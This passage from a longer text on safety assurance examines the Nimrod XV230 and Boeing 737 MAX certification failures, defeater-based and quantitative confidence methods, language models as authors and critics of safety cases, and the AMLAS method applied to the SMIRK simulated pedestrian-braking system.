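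Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The duct dated from about 1969, and two later modifications had made it more dangerous. The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to notice the danger, because new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

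BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's project team managed the contract and decided what to do about the hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, the work BAE Systems handed over in 2004 left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.

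Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the handover took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, said the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. A duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

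The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the review's findings on the people who signed. Baber did not take reasonable care in signing off the project. His head of air vehicle had delegated the whole job to a civilian safety manager who was too inexperienced to run it. QinetiQ's task manager signed off BAE Systems' reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them, and each organisation could say that another was supposed to have checked.

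Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the RAF had used the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s. According to the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent at the time, and Baber's team was under growing pressure to deliver its share. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologised.

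The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove this, but it is more convincing than most such judgements because the engineers had already assigned a number to the fatal hazard.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would start from the dangers. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. The armed forces and their regulator should write them, rather than contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave noted that very few people at the Nimrods' base had known that the safety case existed. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009, *Nimrod Review*. It set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, in April 2010. The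 recommendation that the regulator own each aircraft's risk case is hard to reconcile with the review's emphasis on independence, because a regulator is badly placed to reject a case it owns.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that tilts a surface on the tail, the horizontal stabiliser, to push the nose down. Boeing's engineers assessed the hazard of MCAS acting at the wrong moment, and the company then changed what it could do:

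| | Early design | Design from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggers it | A steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force | A steep angle to the airflow, from one sensor |
| Largest single movement | About 0.6 degrees | About 2.5 degrees |

Boeing's engineers had rated the MCAS hazard in normal flight "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and a higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing reviewed the rating when it expanded MCAS, and kept it. The safety assessment it had given the FAA still described a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees.

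The rating also depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and respond within about four seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the broken sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. US accident investigators criticised this omission in 2019.

The assumption proved wrong almost as soon as a sensor failed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Lion Air flight in October 2018 on which a bad sensor made MCAS push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the spare seat, realised what was happening and told the other two which switches to use. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different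 crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after MCAS had acted four times, killing another 157 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could act repeatedly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who were authorised to represent the FAA knew this, but none of them reported it to the agency.

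Flight-test staff at the FAA knew about the expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, but also that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee's staff considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the certification system was flawed. That is fair if "compliant" means that the process ran as designed, but not all the aircraft matched their approved design. In a later letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen, who had led the House investigation, wrote that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, and that Boeing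 had concealed this for more than a year.

### The 2020 law and delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and any later changes to them, and can face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold it. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must itself validate the assumptions about human behavior. The law also restored the FAA's power to approve individual members of the company units that sign on its behalf, forbade managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems.

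The disclosure rule would have covered the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees if it had been in force in 2016. Under the rule on human behaviour, someone outside Boeing would have seen the four-second assumption. Neither rule does much about assumptions that nobody has written down. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a new model as a change to an old one. Boeing used that rule for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft from 1967.

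In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, in order to meet the delivery schedule. Two weeks later the FAA allowed Boeing to issue final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing had lost that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates certify that an individual aircraft conforms to its approved design and is safe to fly, so they would not have exposed the fault in MCAS, which was part of the design.

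The six parts of an attestation show where the two claims went wrong:

| Part | Nimrod XV230 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Signatories who had not read the reports | A chief engineer who did not know how MCAS worked |
| Object | An old aircraft whose fuel leaks nobody tracked for trends | An assessment of MCAS before its expansion |
| Requirement | Adequate: find catastrophic hazards and control them | Met on paper, with a hazard rating that was too low |
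| Evidence | 40 percent of hazards still open | Simulator tests without the broken sensor |
| Conditions and assumptions | "Safe anyway" after 30 years | Pilots respond in about four seconds |
| Consequence if false | Public criticism of ten people, three years later | Large payments; a jury acquitted the one employee who stood trial |

The weakest row for the Nimrod is the issuer, since anyone who had read the reports would have seen the open hazards. For the 737 MAX it is the object, since a conscientious FAA engineer could have read the whole assessment and still approved the wrong version of MCAS. As for consequences, a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, after the company had agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

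### Confirmation bias and checks that cannot fail

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and explain away the rest. Leveson wanted engineers to search instead for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave had seen the same habit in military safety cases, and later warned that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal is usually a claim that the system is safe.

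The 737 MAX complicates the criticism that safety cases encourage bias. Boeing certified it under American rules, with hazard assessments and findings of compliance but no British-style overall safety case, and its engineers still held a convenient assumption for years. The bias seems to come from wanting approval, whatever form the paperwork takes. A safety case at least states the claim openly, so that opponents can find it.

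Independent challenge is the traditional remedy, but the Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, didn't do the checking its role required. An assessor's report should therefore list what the assessor read, whom they questioned and which doubts they raised, so that readers can see if little was checked. The assessor also needs a manager who tolerates critical findings. Haddon-Cave described a ministry culture that rewarded conformity, and recommended having "Mr Awkward at the back of the room".

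Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander argued in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017) that some safety work raises people's confidence even though it could never have revealed a problem. For example, an audit that checks only whether a hazard log exists will pass a log full of errors. Boeing's simulator test partly had the same defect, because it left out the extra alarms and so could not show whether they would confuse the crew. Engineers can guard against this by writing down, before each test or review, which result would count against the claim, and by not treating the activity as evidence if they cannot think of one.

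Leveson also complained that nobody had good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and the evidence has not improved much since. Major accidents are rare, and governments usually introduce safety cases after a disaster, together with new regulators and new equipment, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate. The companies themselves calculated the 70 percent fall in expected deaths on North Sea platforms. Smaller effects, such as how many design changes a review leads to, are easier to measure. Until researchers have better evidence, an accepted safety case is a reason to believe that someone has examined the argument, and only indirectly a reason to expect fewer deaths.

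### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Eliminative argumentation turns Leveson's search for danger into a method for writing the case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The author lists the reasons to doubt each part of the argument, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate them one by one. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the reasoning for the claim, which may still be true. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence.

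The method expresses progress as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count can also mislead, because it gives every defeater the same weight. If the BAE engineers had scored their hazards this way, about 60% would have counted as resolved, and the fatal one would have been among the rest. They could have raised the score by adding trivial hazards and resolving them.

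Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter framework in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing assurance cases work poorly when engineers applied them to autonomous systems with machine learning. It keeps claims, arguments and evidence, but restricts how an argument may connect them. Each step must follow one of a few standard forms, such as splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making a vague term precise, calculating one value from others, or drawing a claim from an item of evidence. A separate "side claim" states why the step is valid. If the supporting claims and the side claim are all true, the conclusion must be true.

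For the Larch 2 hospital pump, the step from "every listed cause of overdose is controlled" to "the pump is acceptably safe" would need the side claim that the list is complete. In ordinary GSN an author can leave this claim implicit or put it in a justification, but here somebody has to defend it. The doubt remains, and a side claim such as "we have found all the hazards" may be impossible to prove, but a reader can see that the whole case depends on it.

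The framework then has the authors look for defeaters and write opposing arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that while a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The authors must either refute the defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Under this rule, no one could have presented the Nimrod case as finished in 2004.

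Applied literally, the rule lets anyone halt a project by raising objections, so engineers need to address the most serious ones first. The rule also doesn't specify who decides whether a defeater has been refuted. If the person who made the claim decides, the old bias returns. Software can help with some of the checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a way to translate a case into logical rules that a program can reason over. Such a program can expose a contradiction between two claims, but it cannot discover that both are false.

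### One doubt about the Larch 2

Hanna Lind, the independent assessor, raises a defeater against the untested assumption that no single fault both starts the pump's motor and disables its flow sensor. The two parts share a power supply, so a dip in voltage might start the motor and restart the sensor at the same time. The defeater undercuts the argument without disputing the 60 shut-offs in the test report, because nobody had varied the voltage in those tests.

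| Step | Who | Finding | Is the top claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lind | Doubt 1: a voltage dip could affect both parts | No |
| 2 | Tom Weller, test manager | In 4 of 50 forced dips both parts fail; slowest shut-off 4.2 seconds | No |
| 3 | Priya Nair, electronics lead | New hardware revision B gives the sensor its own supply; slowest shut-off in repeated tests 2.5 seconds | Not yet |
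| 4 | Lind | Doubt 2: both supplies use one battery | No |
| 5 | Nair | The motor stops at a higher voltage than the sensor does | Not yet |
| 6 | Lind | Doubt 3: strong interference, as near an MRI scanner, might disturb both | No |
| 7 | Ines Okafor, head of product safety | Accepts doubt 3 and forbids use near scanners | Yes, for revision B |

Running at full speed for 4.2 seconds delivers 1.4 mg of morphine. The claim allowed 1 mg, so Lind was right to doubt it. Revision B reduces the dose to 0.83 mg. The score in the notation of eliminative argumentation is 2|3, which is less informative than the one line of text about MRI scanners.

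At step 3, Larch Medical could have taken the easier option of raising the limit in the claim to 1.5 mg, and the old pump would have passed. Samuel Reyes, the anaesthetist who had agreed to 1 mg, would have had to decide whether the higher limit was medically acceptable. An attestation that names the person behind each definition makes it harder for this kind of change to go unnoticed. Okafor's statement must also specify revision B, or hospitals with older pumps will rely on tests of a circuit they don't have.

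### Putting a number on confidence

Many researchers want to calculate how much confidence a case deserves, rather than only call it "supported". In 2017 Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. Proponents had usually shown one example in which the result looked plausible. When Graydon and Holloway altered such examples, all twelve techniques could give implausible results. Averaging, for example, can hide a complete lack of confidence about one hazard. If a case has ten hazards, with confidence of 0.99 that engineers control each of nine hazards and zero confidence for the tenth, the average is still 0.89.

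A recent proposal avoids that particular mistake. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u that add up to 1. Each is a share of the total T = r + s + W, where r counts the pieces of evidence for the claim, s counts those against it, and W, usually 2, controls how quickly uncertainty falls:

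b = r/T, d = s/T, u = W/T

Hazards that must all be under control combine by a form of multiplication, so one neglected hazard drags down the result. Separate sources of evidence for the same claim reduce the uncertainty, but the author has to choose a different operator if the sources overlap, as two test reports would if both relied on the same faulty timer.

The 60 successful shut-offs of the Larch 2 give b = 0.968, d = 0 and u = 0.032. Splitting the uncertainty equally between the two sides gives an expected value of 61/62, or 0.984. This value is a forecast for the next shut-off under the same conditions, and is much less informative about whether every shut-off will be fast enough. Herd and colleagues then require an explicit opinion on the arrow from evidence to claim, stating how likely the claim is if the evidence holds and how likely it is if the evidence does not. If Lind answers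 0.9 and 0.5, the confidence in the claim is 0.984 × 0.9 + 0.016 × 0.5, or about 0.89.

| Successful runs | Lind's confidence in the step | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 600 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Ten times as much testing raises the result by less than one percentage point, whereas a more sceptical assessor lowers it by 29. The calculation is useful for showing Larch Medical that it should investigate the power supply before ordering more identical runs. It would be a poor threshold for release because the result mostly reflects Lind's opinion, and the method provides no way to check whether 0.9 was a good answer.

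*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods, and their concerns about numerical methods included extra work, poor guidance and doubtful results.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

A full assurance case can run to hundreds of pages of structured, repetitive text, so a language model is an obvious tool for writing one. In *Prompting GPT-4 to Support Automatic Safety Case Generation* (2024), Mithila Sivakumar, Alvine Belle and colleagues compared safety cases generated by GPT-4 with existing ones and found the generated arguments moderately accurate and reasonable. Oluwafemi Odu, Belle and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in argument patterns for particular systems. The models could follow a pattern but sometimes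 mishandled the relationships specific to it. The researchers judged the results worse than an expert's and recommended that people and models share the work.

Other experiments used models as critics. *CoDefeater* (2024) used language models to look for defeaters in the cases for two systems. The models found some that people had already identified, and feasible ones that people had not foreseen. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Gerhard Yu, Belle and colleagues gave four models formal criteria for reviewing cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, but people still had to refine its reviews.

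All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would very probably do better on the same tasks. The larger problem is that the tasks measure quality by similarity to an existing safety case, which may itself be wrong. A model that reproduced the Nimrod case perfectly would have received full marks. A better experiment would give a model the documents that engineers had before an accident too obscure to be in its training data, and test whether it finds the hazard.

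Using a language model to criticise a safety case is nevertheless safer than using it to draft one. An engineer can dismiss a silly defeater in a few minutes, but a fluent, false justification may survive several reviews because it looks like the true sentences around it. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor", and a model can produce similar padding in minutes. Using a model as a critic still risks false comfort if reviewers stop looking for problems once it produces no more objections. If the same model both writes and reviews the case, it is likely to miss the same problems in both roles, much as separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs.

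A language model cannot issue an attestation, because it cannot lose a licence, repair a pump or answer questions in court. The company that sells the model knows nothing about the pump, so responsibility for the text has to stay with the people who would have written it. Weller can vouch for a sentence about 60 shut-offs by comparing it with his records, whoever drafted it. Nair can vouch for a claim about the circuit. Lind should record which defeaters came from a model, which version she used and what she looked for herself. Sentences that explain why the evidence is sufficient are the hardest to vouch for, because there is no record to compare them with. If nobody at Larch Medical can defend such a sentence without asking the model again, Okafor has no basis for signing the claim it supports.

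## The first assurance methods for machine-learning components, from 2018

Someone who signs off on a conventional program relies on a specification, links from each requirement to the code, test coverage measurements, and code review. Machine learning weakens all of this evidence, and since about 2018 engineers have been working out what to use instead. The most complete public example is SMIRK, a Swedish research system that brakes a car for pedestrians in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's safety case together with the test results, so outsiders can check the calculations.

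### What conventional evidence loses

Losing the specification causes the most trouble. When training images replace part of it, it is hard to call a gap in them a mistake. For example, a training set with no children in it is a valid specification of a detector that ignores children. Reviewers can object to the omission only if someone has separately written down who uses the road.

The trail from requirement to code also breaks. SMIRK's detector is a neural network with about 7.5 million weights, so its engineers trace requirements to data instead. A matrix links 12 requirements on the component to 19 requirements on the pictures, for example that they show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. A reviewer can learn from it why somebody collected a picture, but not what the network learned from that picture. (The matrix omits a twentieth data requirement, for pictures of things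 that aren't pedestrians, and the shortage of such pictures turned out to be one of SMIRK's weak points.)

Code coverage means little for a detector, so some researchers have tried to maximise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test pictures activate. But unlike an unexecuted line of ordinary code, an inactive neuron doesn't point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for. Colleagues can review the Python code around SMIRK's detector by reading it, but they can't review the detector this way because it is a 14-megabyte file of numbers.

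Aviation engineers reached a similar view. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, which soon had more than 500 members. The committee compared existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way people develop machine learning. It published its findings in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page "statement of concerns". Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that the committee found the existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

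Three of the committee's leading members, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), gave the reasons in a conference talk, *EUROCAE WG114*. They listed the difficulty of relating code to requirements, specifying and verifying data, testing how a model reacts to small changes in its input, and explaining its outputs. They argued that a learned model relies on correlations, whereas an explanation needs causes, and that a pilot and an accident investigator need different explanations. They wanted engineers to open the black box "to a degree commensurate with its intended use". That is sensible, but the talk listed concerns, and an applicant needs requirements to comply with. The committee's roadmap scheduled the standard for 2022, but the committee missed that date.

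### AMLAS in six stages

The University of York had meanwhile started a research programme on assuring autonomous systems, and SMIRK's engineers used its method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages, which run alongside development. Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, based on a pattern in the guidance. Together the six arguments form the component's safety case. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in use.

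| Stage | Main inputs | Claim to support | Evidence produced | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | The list of allocated requirements | System safety engineer |
| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Measurable targets for the model preserve their meaning | Targets; results of expert review or simulation | Safety engineer, with a specialist in the field of use |
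| 3. Data | The targets | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of how people made them, checks on them | Head of data collection |
| 4. Model learning | Targets, development data, internal test data | The developers chose and trained the model suitably | The model, a log of decisions, internal test results | Lead developer |
| 5. Verification | Model, targets, verification data | The model meets its targets on data it has never met | Independent test results, sometimes mathematical proofs | Verification engineer from outside the development team |
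| 6. Deployment | Model, system requirements, operating scenarios | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | Integration tests, a log of expected errors | System test manager, then whoever monitors it in use |

AMLAS describes what safety engineers, developers and specialists should do, but it doesn't name a signatory, so the last column is a suggestion. The lead developer can explain why the team chose one network over another, but usually has no special knowledge of how pedestrians behave on country roads. Anyone who signed the finished case alone would therefore rely on the knowledge of at least five other people.

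### Scoping and safety requirements for SMIRK

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If one is less than four seconds from a collision, the system sends the current camera picture to the detector, which checks whether it shows a pedestrian. A second learned model, the out-of-distribution check, then tests whether the picture resembles the training data. Finally, hand-written rules test whether the detection is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the later checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

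The engineers limited the operational design domain to single-lane country roads with clear markings, speeds of at most 70 km/h, clear daylight, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. In a workshop, the partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. This could also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. AMLAS takes this analysis as given, and its stage 1 argument explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has found the right requirements. If drivers come to rely on SMIRK and stop watching the road, the component's safety case will therefore not show it.

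Stage 2 turns "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" into targets that engineers can measure. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the targets apply up to 80 metres. The detector must find 93 percent of pedestrians in that range, miss no more than 7 percent within 50 metres, and produce at most one false detection per thousand images. It must also detect pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. The team added size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the requirements, which is good evidence that such inspections are useful.

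The numerical targets are weakly justified. The 93 percent figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research papers inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The team checked that SMIRK could reach 93 percent and that the system worked at that level, but this does not show that 93 percent is safe enough.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a better way to set a performance target, using a car that must recognise stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because a camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, they can then work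 out the share of pictures in which the detector must recognise the sign. In the paper's example, this is 95 percent of pictures within 80 metres. The numbers are illustrative, but a safety engineer who followed these steps could defend the target to an assessor.

### Eight figures and five shapes

The data stage has four tests. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete enough to cover its variations, balanced between the kinds of thing in it, and accurately labelled. SMIRK's engineers generated all their pictures in the simulator, using eight human figures and five simple shapes. Each figure performed the same 616 scripted walks, at different speeds, angles and distances. The team divided the figures between three data sets:

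| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Dividing the figures this way makes the test demanding, because the training pictures showed no children or construction workers. If the engineers had split the pictures at random, the same people would have appeared in both training and verification.

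Accurate labels took almost no work, because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. Real pictures take more. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the irrelevant signs, and the people who draw the labels need training in how to mark a partly hidden sign. To check the balance of their data, SMIRK's engineers compared their pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57 percent of pedestrians killed but 50 percent of the data, because the team raised the share of women for fairness.

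The data's completeness is much harder to defend. The pedestrian figures cover the simulator's catalogue, but in that catalogue every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. The data has even less variety in things other than pedestrians. Only about 2 percent of the development pictures contain no person, and most of those show an empty road. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless an engineer puts it there, so the data includes no dogs, signposts or blowing plastic bags. Whoever was in charge of the data could vouch that it covers the simulated road thoroughly, but could say very little about how well it covers a real road.

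### What the detector achieved

The developers trained the network from scratch, with ten passes through the data. They then chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 for reporting a pedestrian, which kept false detections at one per thousand images in held-out development data. A lower threshold would find more people but produce more false detections. The log of such decisions is the main evidence for stage 4, and the lead developer is the natural person to answer for it.

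For stage 5, engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not helped build the model, tested it on 208,884 verification images. The model draws a box around each person it detects. The testers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two covered. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a correct detection, and a lower score as a false one.

| Target on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
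|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector fails the target for false detections without the check, but the independent verification concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements with it. The fourth row is doubtful because the written requirement is that 99 percent of runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail, while the results table applies a limit of 3 percent. One of the figures may be a mistake, and if the written requirement is correct, SMIRK failed it.

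The number of images also makes the testing look more extensive than it was. The 202,712 pictures of pedestrians show three figures on 1,848 scripted walks, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

Evidence for this stage can come from proofs as well as testing. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove for a given picture that no amount of fog below a certain level will change the network's output. Engineers can then compare that level with the worst fog they expect. Such proofs cover only the pictures that the engineers tried, and the methods do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. A proof about fog would not help SMIRK, because its operating conditions exclude fog.

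### The construction worker

SMIRK's out-of-distribution check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training data. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. The engineers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera picture, but the background obscured the differences between people and shapes. It worked better on only the contents of the detector's box. It remained unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects nearer than 10 metres.

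Within 80 metres, the check reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for every false detection removed. The trade-off is worse than this ratio suggests, because roughly half of the 330 false detections were children whom the detector had found but boxed badly, and braking for them is correct.

In the published tables, all 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them, or 92 percent, were pictures of adult men. The only adult man in the verification data is the construction worker. Every figure performed the same walks, so about a third of the pictures within 50 metres show him. That puts his miss rate at that range at 8 or 9 percent, above the 7 percent limit for pedestrians as a whole. The corresponding rate for children is 0.81 percent, although Borg and colleagues call them the most troublesome group.

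The check was probably working as designed. A man in work clothes looks unlike the three figures in the development data, and the engineers had required SMIRK to reject input that does not resemble the training data. They had also required it to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. SMIRK cannot satisfy both requirements when a person wears unfamiliar clothes. This conflict is visible in the requirements before anyone trains a network, and a specialist who knew that people repair country roads might have spotted it in stage 2.

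Adding the construction worker to the training data would probably fix this case. But he would then no longer be an unfamiliar figure, and the verification engineers would need another one to test whether the check had improved in general or only for him.

The overall miss rate of 3.2 percent does not show that one kind of person carries nearly all the extra risk from the check. A team could still defend the check. The hazard analysis rated ghost braking as uncontrollable and a missed pedestrian as something the driver can correct, so the team might accept many misses to avoid a few false alarms. SMIRK also braked for the worker in all four full-system tests that included him. An attestation for such a system should give the results for each group and name the person who accepted the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

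### Deployment, and who put their name to it

In stage 6, engineers test the component inside the complete system. The SMIRK team identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, and chose 25 that together include every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about a second, too little to avoid a collision even with a perfect detector. In the other, braking cut the speed at impact from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The system also ignored the simple shapes in all 13 tests designed to provoke ghost braking, but every shape had the same crude radar signature, so these tests show little about how the radar would respond to real objects.

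Markus Borg, Jens Henriksson and Kasper Socha, who work for RISE and Semcon, decided that the tests of the two main safety requirements had passed. RISE and Semcon had built the model, so this final judgement on the system was less clearly independent than the detector's test results, for which Infotiv provided independence.

A real product would also need evidence from use. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to monitor whether the component still meets its requirements and, separately, whether those requirements are still the right ones. They cite a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. AMLAS users had to reopen its hazard analysis after deployment because the system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, which nobody had listed as a hazard. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer in the vehicle changes its weights, so engineers must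 repeat the verification on the compressed version.

SMIRK is a braking system that exists only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle and that they take no responsibility if someone does. They report that the industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. They therefore removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. The resulting safety case is public and unusually detailed, but it is not a named attestation. The partners' reluctance over a simulated system suggests that companies will need strong reasons to sign for one used on the road.

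### Adelard's templates, ISO/PAS 8800 and York's later work

Adelard, the consultancy behind the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, published its own templates for autonomous systems in 2021. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they cover requirements, hazard analysis, sensors that use machine learning, and monitors that supervise them. Paterson and colleagues criticize templates of this kind for giving no guidance on linking the argument to model development. They are promoting a rival method, but the criticism has some merit, because a team that follows AMLAS knows which document to produce next.

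Adelard's approach addresses two weaknesses in SMIRK. Its argument nodes would require an author to explain why 93 percent is enough. A template for monitors also prompts an author to ask whether a monitor is separate from the component it supervises. In SMIRK's case, the out-of-distribution check is itself a learned model, trained on images from the same development data as the detector.

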